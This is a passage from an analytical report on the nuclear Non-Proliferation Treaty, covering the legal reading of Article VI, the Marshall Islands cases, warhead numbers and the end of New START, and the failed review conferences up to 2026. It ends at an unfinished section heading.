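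The Court gave little reasoning on this point. It quoted the article, declared that the duty went beyond conduct to a result, and cited United Nations resolutions in favour of disarmament, but it did not examine the word "pursue" or the negotiations of the 1960s. Roscini, who is much more willing than Ford to find the nuclear powers in breach, also concludes that the text does not support a duty to succeed. The Court's view is easier to defend if the parties owe the duty collectively. Ford grants that they might arguably be collectively in breach, though this would not identify the state at fault.

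An advisory opinion does not bind states. It gives the Court's view of the law to the body that requested it, and in 1996 the judges did not consider whether any government had complied with Article VI. Such an opinion can still carry political weight. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a campaigners' account, credits the 1996 opinion with leading to the ban treaty, because the judges had found a duty to negotiate but no existing prohibition.

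### Whether conference commitments bind

Joyner's case against the five nuclear-weapon states does not depend on the Court's opinion. He holds that non-proliferation, peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament are three equal purposes of the treaty, exchanged for one another. A reviewer of his book for the Arms Control Association accuses him of using facts selectively, but agrees that the non-nuclear states obtained the articles on energy and disarmament once they joined the negotiation. Joyner also argues that the parties have specified what Article VI means through the texts they adopted by consensus in 1995, 2000 and 2010.

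The argument rests on Article 31(3)(a) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires an interpreter to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what their treaty means. If the thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament that the NPT's parties adopted in 2000 are such an agreement, they define the "effective measures" in Article VI, and a nuclear power that ignores them breaks the treaty.

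Hayashi tests the claim against conclusions that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, issued in 2018. An agreement of this kind must include every party. But 175 of 179 parties attended the conference in 1995, 158 of 187 in 2000 and 172 of 190 in 2010. The Netherlands has suggested that a decision can count despite absences if the conference followed its rules. That is sensible, especially because all five nuclear-weapon states attended all three conferences and the absent states did not object.

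The greater difficulty is that the parties must agree in substance, and a consensus decision shows only that nobody formally objected. The New Agenda Coalition treats the steps as necessary to carry out Article VI, while the nuclear powers treat them as optional. In 2003 the United States said it no longer supported all thirteen. Hayashi concludes that the texts are not subsequent agreements.

Much of her evidence consists of statements made after the conferences, which is a weakness, because few agreements would last if a government could cancel one by changing its mind three years later. The wording of the 2000 document is better evidence for her conclusion. As Ford notes, the parties called the steps practical ways to implement the article and did not claim to be interpreting it. But in one passage the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, leading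 to the nuclear disarmament "to which all States parties are committed under article VI". This is harder for Ford to explain, because it comes close to saying what the article means, and the parties repeated it in 2010. In *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (Hudson Institute, 2010), he acknowledges the phrase but argues that the rest of the 2000 text shows its drafters understood that the duty was to pursue negotiations.

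The commitments still have some legal use. Hayashi suggests treating them as a supplementary aid to interpretation, which a court may consult but need not follow. They can also serve as evidence of good faith. Ford accepts that carrying them out would help to show compliance, but denies that ignoring them proves a breach. Still, a government that drops such a commitment without offering another route to the same goal will find its good faith harder to defend.

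### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. The Court can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance, with some exceptions, but the other six did not consent, so only three cases went ahead. The Marshall Islands accused Britain of breaching its duties to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to end the arms race, and of failing to act in good faith. It also argued that, because Article VI binds non-nuclear states too, Britain was preventing them from fulfilling their own obligations.

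India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, so the claims against them depended on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. In 1996 the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, thought it "not unreasonable" to believe that the duty to negotiate and achieve disarmament had become customary. Roscini disagrees, arguing that a custom about nuclear weapons could hardly form when the states that have them act against it.

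The judges never reached these questions. On 5 October 2016 they dismissed all three cases, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. According to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a summary by the law firm Fietta, the applicant had to prove from the facts that a dispute existed. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear-armed states in general terms at the 2014 conference in Nayarit, but the majority did not think this was enough to make Britain, India or Pakistan aware of a specific legal claim. The vote was nine to seven for India and Pakistan. For Britain it was eight to eight, and the court's president, Ronny Abraham of France, broke the tie with his casting vote.

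Lawfare's *Marshall Islands’ Disarmament Cases Backfire* called the legal claim ambitious, since the treaty requires only good-faith negotiation. The court dismissed the cases without deciding what Article VI means, so the dismissals neither support nor refute that criticism. The judges split evenly in the case against Britain. Half would have found that a dispute existed, though some of them might then have accepted Britain's other objections.

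A state could easily avoid the same defeat by sending a diplomatic note naming the breach before going to court. The larger obstacle now is finding a nuclear-weapon state to sue. In February 2017 Britain stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over nuclear disarmament cases unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also agree to have the case heard. None of the others accepts compulsory jurisdiction, so a non-nuclear state cannot take any of the five to the Court over Article VI unless the state being sued consents.

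### What would settle the meaning

The General Assembly could vote by majority to request another advisory opinion, this time about Article VI itself, which would remove Ford's complaint that nobody had asked the court about it. The judges would have to decide whether the parties must conclude negotiations or only attempt them, whether nuclear disarmament may wait for general disarmament or for better relations between the great powers, and whether the texts of 2000 and 2010 interpret the treaty. The opinion would still not bind any government, and the judges would need evidence of which governments had offered talks and which had refused to find against any particular state.

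The parties could settle the meaning of Article VI themselves with a binding interpretation. Ford concedes that a review conference could agree on one, though he denies that the 2000 conference did so. To meet Hayashi's conditions, the agreed text would have to state that it was an interpretation, and both the five nuclear-weapon states and the parties absent from the conference would have to accept it as one. The alternative is to amend the treaty, but any of the five can veto an amendment.

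The five nuclear-weapon states have little reason to accept a stricter duty, and the non-nuclear states have little reason to endorse Ford's reading. Without an agreed meaning of Article VI, South Africa can keep calling the nuclear powers lawbreakers while the United States maintains that it complies in full.

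## How far the disarmament promises have been kept

The parties have agreed on two lists of disarmament measures, the thirteen "practical steps" of 2000 and the first 22 actions of a 64-action plan from 2010. Whatever their legal force, these lists record what the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to do.

Much of the wording is too vague to check. Nobody can measure how far a government has accepted general and complete disarmament as its ultimate aim. The promises in the table are specific enough to compare with events, and nearly all of them appear in both texts.

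| Promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cut arsenals further | Partly kept, now going into reverse |
| Bring the 1996 test-ban treaty into force | Unkept |
| Carry out no test explosions in the meantime | Kept, unless an American accusation against China is true |
| Negotiate an end to the production of material for weapons | Unkept |
| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role in security policy | Unkept |
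| Report regularly on progress | Partly kept |

### Counting the warheads

The usual figures for the world's arsenals come from a small team around Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda. The team publishes through both the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Federation of American Scientists, so agreement between the two bodies doesn't independently confirm the figures. The American figure is based on official releases, while the figures for Israel and Pakistan are much less certain.

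*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. By Malaysia's count, the five nuclear-weapon states still had a little over 41,000 in 1995. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,187 in January 2026, down from 12,241 a year earlier.

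That total includes 2,442 retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. The other 9,745 are usable. Some are on missiles or at bomber bases, and the rest are in storage and would need some preparation before use.

| State | Usable, 2025 | Usable, 2026 | Retired, 2026 | Total, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
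| China | 600 | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All nine | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The same estimates support two opposite accounts. A diplomat from a nuclear power can start at the peak and count every warhead:

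(70,300 − 12,187) ÷ 70,300 = 82.7 per cent fewer

A campaigner can count only usable warheads and start in 2017, when they reached a low of 9,272 according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026):

(9,745 − 9,272) ÷ 9,272 = 5.1 per cent more

Both sums are correct, but 1986 is a poor starting point for judging promises made in 2000 and 2010. Kristensen and colleagues note that officials often credit recent arms-control agreements with the fall in warhead numbers, although the vast majority of it happened in the 1990s. The American record since 2000 is a better test. According to figures the government later released, the United States had about 10,600 usable warheads in 2000 and 3,748 in September 2023, a cut of almost two-thirds. Much of the cut came under President George W. Bush, whose government had disowned some of the thirteen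 steps, so the steps were evidently not the reason for it.

The campaigner's figure also needs careful reading. Of the 131 usable warheads added during 2025, 91 are Russian, and Kristensen and Korda attribute most of that rise to a reassessment of Russia's short-range weapons. The other 40 belong to China, India and North Korea. The year's growth may therefore be mostly a correction to earlier estimates. The longer trend is better supported, because the American stockpile shrank slightly after 2017 while China's grew from about 270 warheads to 620.

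The world's total number of warheads falls each year only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads faster than all nine nuclear states are adding new ones. The United States dismantled just 184 in 2020, the last year for which Kristensen and Korda give a figure. At that rate it would finish dismantling its retired warheads in about seven years, and after that the total could fall only if some state reduced its usable stockpile.

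Dismantling warheads is also not always permanent. The United States keeps nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads at a plant in Texas, and could in principle build some of them into new weapons. Russia took a step that is harder to undo when, between 1993 and 2013, it diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, mostly from Soviet warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations.

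### The end of New START

The 2000 list called for START II to come into force. This 1993 treaty between the United States and Russia would have eliminated land-based long-range missiles carrying several warheads. The list also called for the two countries to conclude START III and preserve their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In June 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. They never concluded START III.

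The most important later agreement between the United States and Russia was New START, signed in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The limits did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons. Kristensen and Korda count about 1,670 deployed long-range American warheads, which is above 1,550 but did not breach the treaty, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

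New START had weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 President Biden and President Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* reports that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing the war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The two governments also stopped exchanging data that year.

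In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called it "badly negotiated" that day, DW (2026) reported. For the first time since 1972 the two largest nuclear powers had no agreed limits on their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

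Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament a week later that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Without inspections or data, outsiders have to rely on satellites and intelligence to judge whether either side is within those limits.

The United States could exceed the New START limits without building any new warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its 400 land-based missiles carry one warhead each and that it has another 400 in storage for them. Its submarines carry about 970 of the 1,895 warheads made for their missiles. That leaves about 1,325 in reserve, though loading them would take time and the missiles may not have room for them all. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia might win a race to load stored warheads.

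The American case for letting New START expire was that it left out China. Thomas DiNanno, the official in charge of arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026). He also complained that New START did not cover short-range weapons, in which Russia has a large lead. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason Washington could not have kept the limits while it sought a better treaty.

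On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on "reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Negotiations were still not under way in December.

### Tests and bomb material

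The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. It will come into force only when 44 named states, all of which had reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. The United States Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Seven months later, the American delegation joined a consensus calling for its early entry into force. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

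That left nine of the 44 missing. The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed the treaty but have no ratification in force, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Egypt and Iran weaken this part of their complaint against the nuclear powers by not ratifying the treaty themselves.

The five have done better at refraining from nuclear tests. None has announced a test since France and China stopped in 1996, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since then. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions.

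The United States also accuses China of secret nuclear testing in 2020. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, raised the charge in his opening speech to the 2026 review conference. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, replied that his country honoured its testing moratorium and urged others to consider the consequences of resuming tests. Officials from the two countries have since met quietly to discuss the charge.

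The dispute is hard to settle because monitoring stations can miss very small explosions. The test-ban treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspected site only once it is in force, and it cannot enter into force until several more states, including the United States and China, ratify it.

The parties have made even less progress on bomb material. The 2000 list called for a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, with talks to finish within five years. The Conference on Disarmament has never properly started those talks. Pakistan has blocked them since 2009, arguing that a halt would lock in India's larger stocks. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce such material, and analysts think China stopped long ago, so the treaty would mostly constrain states outside the NPT. North Korea and Pakistan are still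 adding to their stocks.

### New weapons and more secrecy

The nuclear powers describe much of their spending as modernisation, meaning the replacement of ageing weapons. Neither list forbids this, and leaving old warheads alone does not make them safer. But Kristensen and Korda judge that the programmes go well beyond maintenance. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its navy, which they consider a direct violation of a pledge it made in 1992. It also plans to bring an upgraded submarine missile into service in 2039, which is hard to reconcile with the "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 to eliminate its arsenal.

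Problems within the weapons programmes have slowed plans for new nuclear weapons more than diplomacy has. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and a failed test in 2025 damaged its launch site.

China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. It has built three large fields of missile silos and, by American estimates, loaded more than 100 missiles into them. Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that those missiles carry nuclear warheads. In 2022 the Pentagon predicted that China would have 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

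Britain and France, which had cut their arsenals after the Cold War, have also changed direction. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling from 225 to 260. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal.

The nuclear states at first made progress on their promise to give nuclear weapons a smaller role. In 2010 the United States said it would not use them against non-nuclear members that kept to the NPT. Since then the nuclear states have mostly moved the other way. In November 2024 Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. It also says it has stationed some in Belarus, though no public evidence yet confirms that the warheads are there. Britain is buying aircraft that can drop American nuclear bombs, which will restore a role its air force gave up in 1998. China still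 promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it is building the radars and satellites that would let it launch its missiles before incoming ones landed.

The five nuclear-weapon states made a good start on reporting. They agreed on a common format and submitted national reports in 2014, as the 2010 plan had asked, although the Chinese and Russian reports contained few numbers. The United States published the size of its stockpile for most of the 2010s, stopped in 2019 and has since published it only intermittently. Britain stopped publishing its figure in 2021, and France stopped in 2026. A draft document at the 2026 review conference would have given other states a formal session at the next conference to question the five about their reports, but the conference did not adopt the document.

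### Whether cuts must wait for better security

The five nuclear-weapon states attribute the shortfall to poor international security. In January 2022 they said they wanted a "security environment more conducive to progress on disarmament", as quoted by Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Ford had made much the same case as an American official in 2018, when he began a dialogue with other governments on creating the conditions for disarmament. On this view, a country that cut its arsenal while its rivals were arming would tempt them to take advantage, so relations have to improve before deep cuts.

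The nuclear powers' argument that insecurity holds back disarmament has some historical support, since the steepest cuts came just after the Cold War ended. But some of the clearest failures also came in those calm years. The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 and the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, when Russia was weak and China had a few hundred warheads at most. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits in 1972, when they were still enemies. The nuclear powers also cause much of the insecurity they cite. Russia invaded Ukraine weeks after joining the 2022 statement.

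Security concerns excuse some broken promises better than others. Russia has a serious reason not to disarm alone while the United States keeps 3,700 usable warheads. It is harder to see how Britain would endanger itself by publishing the size of its stockpile, as it did until 2021.

Chinese officials defend their country's record by saying that the United States and Russia have "special and primary responsibilities" and must make deep cuts first. The United States does have six times as many usable warheads as China, and Russia seven times as many. But the 2000 list asked all five nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals, and China has more than doubled its own since 2017.

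Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he cut 2,000 warheads, which he called "a hard thing to do". If his account is accurate, the deal would have left the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times China's number. Xi's published remarks before the Shenzhen meeting left out the usual demand that others cut first, which may or may not mean China has softened it.

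The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with measures that require no cuts, such as advance notice of missile launches among China, Russia and the United States. A more ambitious idea is for China to join the other two in observing New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China would probably stay under that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so Beijing could easily accept the limit. But it would not require China to remove any warheads, and without inspections the United States and Russia might not trust the arrangement for long.

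## Why the review conferences of 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 failed

The parties drew up both of their disarmament lists at review conferences, in 2000 and 2010. The three conferences since 2010 have all ended without an agreed outcome document. Failure was common before that too, and in all, six of the eleven conferences have ended without one.

### The record since 1975

| Year | Substantive text agreed? | Result or main dispute |
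|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Final declaration reviewing the treaty |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, above all a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1985 | Yes | Final declaration that recorded a disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | The test ban again |
| 1995 | In part | Permanent extension and its accompanying texts, but no agreed review of the previous five years |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps |
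| 2005 | No | The agenda, the 2000 commitments, Iran and Israel |
| 2010 | Yes | 64-action plan, with the review section in the president's name only |
| 2015 | No | A conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

The 1995 conference is hard to classify. After the 2015 failure, the United Nations University wrote that the parties had never agreed on a substantive text at two consecutive conferences. Since the 2000 conference produced one, that is true only if 1995 counts as a failure.

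Three failures in a row had never happened before. If 1995 counts as a success, the parties failed at three of their first eight conferences. Had each later conference carried the same risk, the chance of three straight failures would have been

(3/8)³ ≈ 0.05

or about one in nineteen. If 1995 counts as a failure, the chance rises to one in eight. Eight conferences are too few to fix a failure rate with any confidence, so the recent run probably reflects a real change but could be partly bad luck.

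The 1980 and 1990 conferences failed because the two classes of states quarrelled openly over nuclear testing. Non-aligned governments wanted a complete ban, and the United States and Britain would not promise one. In 1990 Mexico refused to drop the demand. The 1985 conference reached agreement despite the same quarrel because the drafters wrote that the parties, "except for certain States", regretted the lack of a test-ban treaty. The exceptions were the United States and Britain, and the next lines gave their view. Iran and Iraq, then at war, also quarrelled over Iraqi attacks on an Iranian nuclear plant, and the conference handled that dispute by recording what each had said.

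### How one state can stop a text

When a conference decides by consensus, a government that dislikes a text can stay silent when the president declares it adopted and read out its reservations afterwards, as Malaysia and Nigeria did in 1995. If one delegation does object, the conference adopts none of the document, because the parties negotiate it as a package in which a concession on safeguards may be traded for one on disarmament. Elbahtimy (2026), a King's College London researcher who followed the 2026 conference in New York, describes this in *The Clock Ticks Down* as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

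Much of each text is uncontroversial. For example, the non-nuclear-weapon states reaffirm their promise not to receive nuclear weapons in nearly the same sentence in the past documents reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the 30-page draft of 2015 (United Nations, 2015) and the 36-page text of 2022, the last two both United Nations working papers. Delegations fight over a few paragraphs, and a state that cares enough about one of them can block the whole text.

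The conference's rules of procedure allow a vote. If the parties cannot agree on a matter of substance, the president must put off the vote for 48 hours and keep looking for agreement, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. No review conference has adopted an outcome document that way. One obstacle is the delay, since presidents tend to circulate their last draft a day or less before the conference ends. The larger obstacle is that a promise to disarm means little if the states with the weapons voted against it. In 2022 a vote would have gone heavily against Russia, and Russia would have ignored the result.

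The president also has some power over who gets blamed for a failure. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes the president's choice on the last day. If the president tables a draft that most delegations support, the remaining objectors must either give way or block it publicly. If the president withholds it, nobody has to take the blame. Governments dislike being the only spoiler, so the threat of tabling a text can get them to give way.

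The consensus rule also makes failures hard to explain. Once one state has said it will block the text, others that object can stay silent and let it take the blame. A state that appears to have blocked the text alone may therefore not have been the only one opposed to it.

### 2005: the agenda

The 2005 conference opened on 2 May with no agenda. The United States, under President George W. Bush, did not want the agenda to treat the promises of 2000 as the standard for the review, because it had disowned some of them. Egypt insisted that the conference work from the results of 1995 and 2000. The conference president, Sérgio Duarte of Brazil, got an agenda adopted on 11 May. The delegations then argued for another week over which committee or sub-committee would discuss what, and had little more than a week left for the treaty itself.

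At the 2005 conference, the United States wanted to concentrate on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and on Iran, which had hidden its uranium enrichment for almost two decades. Iran pointed to the American record on disarmament and would not accept a text that criticised Iran. Egypt wanted the conference to put pressure on Israel. The committees could not agree on their reports, and the final document recorded little more than attendance and procedure.

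The Acronym Institute found that disarmament looked less divisive in 2005 than at earlier conferences, but that nearly every opening speaker stressed the need for the test-ban treaty to enter into force soon. Two-thirds of the speakers asked for more progress on the thirteen steps. The institute thinks the worry that governments would sideline the promises of 2000 was an important factor in Egypt's obstruction.

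The division between the two classes explains the 2005 failure better than it explains the later ones. The delegations spent more than two weeks arguing, in effect, about whether a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states still counted after one of them had changed its mind. But Egypt and Iran were also protecting their own interests, and less rigid tactics on either side would at least have left more time for other business.

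### 2015: the Middle East conference

By 2010 nothing had come of the 1995 resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, so that year's review conference recommended that the United Nations Secretary-General, Russia, Britain and the United States convene a regional conference by 2012. The National Interest's *A Missed Nonproliferation Opportunity* describes considerable preparatory work. It also describes Israel's position that it could discuss nuclear weapons only as part of the region's wider security problems, and would consider joining the treaty only once it was at peace with its neighbours. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place that year. Israeli and Arab diplomats later met informally in Switzerland but did not agree on an agenda.

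In 2015 Egypt and the other Arab states wanted to take the zone conference out of the sponsors' hands. The final draft, which appeared on the eve of the closing session, instructed the Secretary-General to convene the conference by 1 March 2016, so the sponsors would no longer have been able to postpone it. The United States rejected what it called an arbitrary deadline, and Britain and Canada sided with it. According to the United Nations University, all three said they were not against a zone process in principle, depending on the details.

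The quarrel was about the treaty's bargain as well as the region. A draft by the chair of the sub-committee on regional questions, reproduced in SIPRI (2016), described the 1995 resolution as part of the basis on which the parties had extended the treaty without a vote, and as valid until its goals were achieved. On that reading, the United States and Britain, two of the resolution's three sponsors, owed the Arab states something in return for the treaty's permanence and were refusing to deliver it on a fixed date. The Americans could answer that a disarmament conference would not be useful without Israel, the only country in the region with nuclear weapons, and that Israel would not come on those terms.

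The 2015 conference was also in trouble over disarmament. The European Leadership Network says the dispute over the Middle East zone may have been the "coup de grâce" for a meeting that was already struggling. More than 150 non-nuclear states supported the humanitarian initiative that led to the ban treaty, and many of them said new evidence about the effects of nuclear weapons required a change of policy. France loudly disagreed, and many of the initiative's supporters were dissatisfied with the draft final document. Even so, when the president asked for consensus, only the United States, Britain and Canada formally objected.

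The Arab states then took the proposal to the General Assembly, which in December 2018 asked the Secretary-General to convene the conference. The Middle Eastern states have met in New York most years since November 2019, though Israel and the United States stay away. The sessions have not brought a zone any closer, but they have given Egypt another place to press its case. That may be one reason disagreement over the zone did not cause the 2022 and 2026 review conferences to fail.

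### 2022: the Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. When the review conference met that August, shells were landing on the site. European governments wanted the outcome document to address the danger, and the draft contained several paragraphs on it. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy's *2022 NPT Review Conference* (2022) identifies the paragraph Russia could least accept, which stressed the need for the competent Ukrainian authorities to control the plant. By accepting it, Russia would have agreed that its occupation of the plant should end.

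Russia was the only state to object on 26 August 2022, the last evening of the conference. Its delegate cited "objections on key points which have a political dimension", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review*, and called many of the comments on Ukraine anti-Russian. The European Union said it had been ready to join the consensus.

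Most non-nuclear states were unhappy with the text for other reasons. The president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, had issued a consolidated draft of 195 paragraphs on the Monday of the last week. The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt responded that "maintenance of the status quo is not good enough", according to the Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference*. The association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* reports that the five nuclear-weapon states had jointly rejected proposals for specific disarmament steps with dates. They did so behind closed doors, while the war in Ukraine was in its sixth month.

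Reaching Critical Will's *Tenth NPT Review Conference concludes its work* reports that the other delegations were nevertheless willing to accept a weak document to have some result. The 2022 failure is therefore the easiest to attribute to a single cause, the war in Ukraine. If Zlauvinen had dropped the Zaporizhzhia plant from the text, Russia would probably not have blocked it. Ukraine and its European allies might then have objected instead, but that dispute would also have been about the war.

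### 2026: Iran

Four years later Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam tried to avoid his predecessors' mistakes. The meeting ran from 27 April to 22 May, and he circulated a first draft on 6 May. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) describes it as 13 concise pages that avoided the wording most likely to start arguments about wars. Four revisions followed, which United Nations documents number Rev.1 to Rev.4, though some accounts call the last one CRP.4.

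Delegations argued over Iran from the first day. The Non-Aligned Movement had nominated it as one of the conference's 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents, and the United States led a long objection. Four states, including the United Arab Emirates, eventually dissociated themselves from the election on the record. The United States and many Western governments wanted the document to mention that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, while Iran wanted it to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants.

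The first draft mentioned both the attacks on Iran and the board's finding. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) compares the successive versions and shows how each side lost its wording. Viet left the attacks out of the first revision, which displeased the Iranians, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026). That revision also omitted the board's finding. The third revision added a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" and dropped the earlier support for a diplomatic solution.

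Viet dealt with most other disputes by cutting. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, counts 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision and 45 in the third. The United Nations' own account of the closing session and Elbahtimy's two analyses show what went:

| Subject | In an earlier draft | In the final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's safeguards | Concern at the IAEA board's finding; support for a diplomatic solution | One paragraph in brackets, with the new sentence on Iran |
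| Attacks on nuclear plants | "Grave concerns" at the attacks on Iranian plants | An appeal to refrain from attacks, with no country named |
| Zaporizhzhia | The IAEA's five safety principles for the plant | General wording on nuclear plants in war zones |
| North Korea | A paragraph on ending its programme | Nothing |
| American and Russian arsenals | An appeal to keep to New START's limits | Nothing |
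| Nuclear sharing | Concern at possible new arrangements | Nothing |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | An appeal to maintain it at all times | Nothing |
| Permanence of the treaty | A statement that it does not imply permanent possession | Nothing |
| Reports by the five | A session to question each of them at every review conference | A "private plenary", in the next cycle only |

Nearly every cut removed something that a nuclear-weapon state disliked. Flatoff and Kimball write that the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia were apparently cut because of Russian objections, and that this angered Japan, South Korea and several European governments. The appeal to observe New START was cut because Washington regarded the treaty as obsolete. The wording on attacks also changed, from plants "devoted to peaceful purposes" in the second revision to only those "devoted exclusively" to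 them in the fourth, which would let Washington argue that Iran's did not qualify.

The non-nuclear states did save some of the language they wanted. The United States tried to remove support for the test-ban treaty, but most other delegations refused, and the final draft still said that the five nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify it. On arms control, however, they were asked only for "constructive dialogue" that might lead to later discussions.

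On the evening of 21 May the secretariat sent out the fourth revision. Only the paragraph on Iran was in brackets, which mark wording that the parties have not agreed. The next morning Viet dealt with procedural business, told the delegations that the text would not achieve consensus, and suspended the meeting for further consultations. The session lasted twelve minutes, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026).

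Viet spent the day rewording and rearranging the text, and at about half past four he concluded that it would not work. He later told reporters that he could table a text "that country A I know will block" or change it slightly and have country B block it instead (UNifeed, *UN / Nuclear Weapons Non-Proliferation*, 2026). He withheld the text because he wanted to remain neutral.

Viet's choice not to table the text is defensible. In 2022 only one state opposed the wording that most delegations supported, and tabling it showed which one. In 2026 Viet would have had to decide whether Iran or the United States would appear to be at fault. The Americans said they would have joined the consensus if the disputed sentence had stayed in, but Iran would have objected. If it had been removed, the Americans would probably have objected instead. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No.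 9* (2026) reports that some delegations thanked him for not deepening the divisions. But his choice spared both governments public blame, and fear of that blame is almost the only thing that stops a government from blocking a text.

The parties had solved almost the same problem in 2010. According to diplomats cited by the Jewish Journal, Iran had threatened to veto any final declaration that named it, and the adopted text did not mention Iran. The text instead recommended diplomatic responses to doubts about any member's compliance, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. The Obama administration wanted an agreement and accepted this, even while it pressed for new sanctions on Iran. In 2026 the United States, which had gone to war with Iran that February, would not accept a text that left Iran out. On joining the treaty, Iran had promised never to acquire nuclear weapons,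 so the disputed sentence added little to its legal duties. But accepting it after the attacks, in a document that did not mention them, would have been a political defeat for Iran.

### Whether the two classes of states caused the failures

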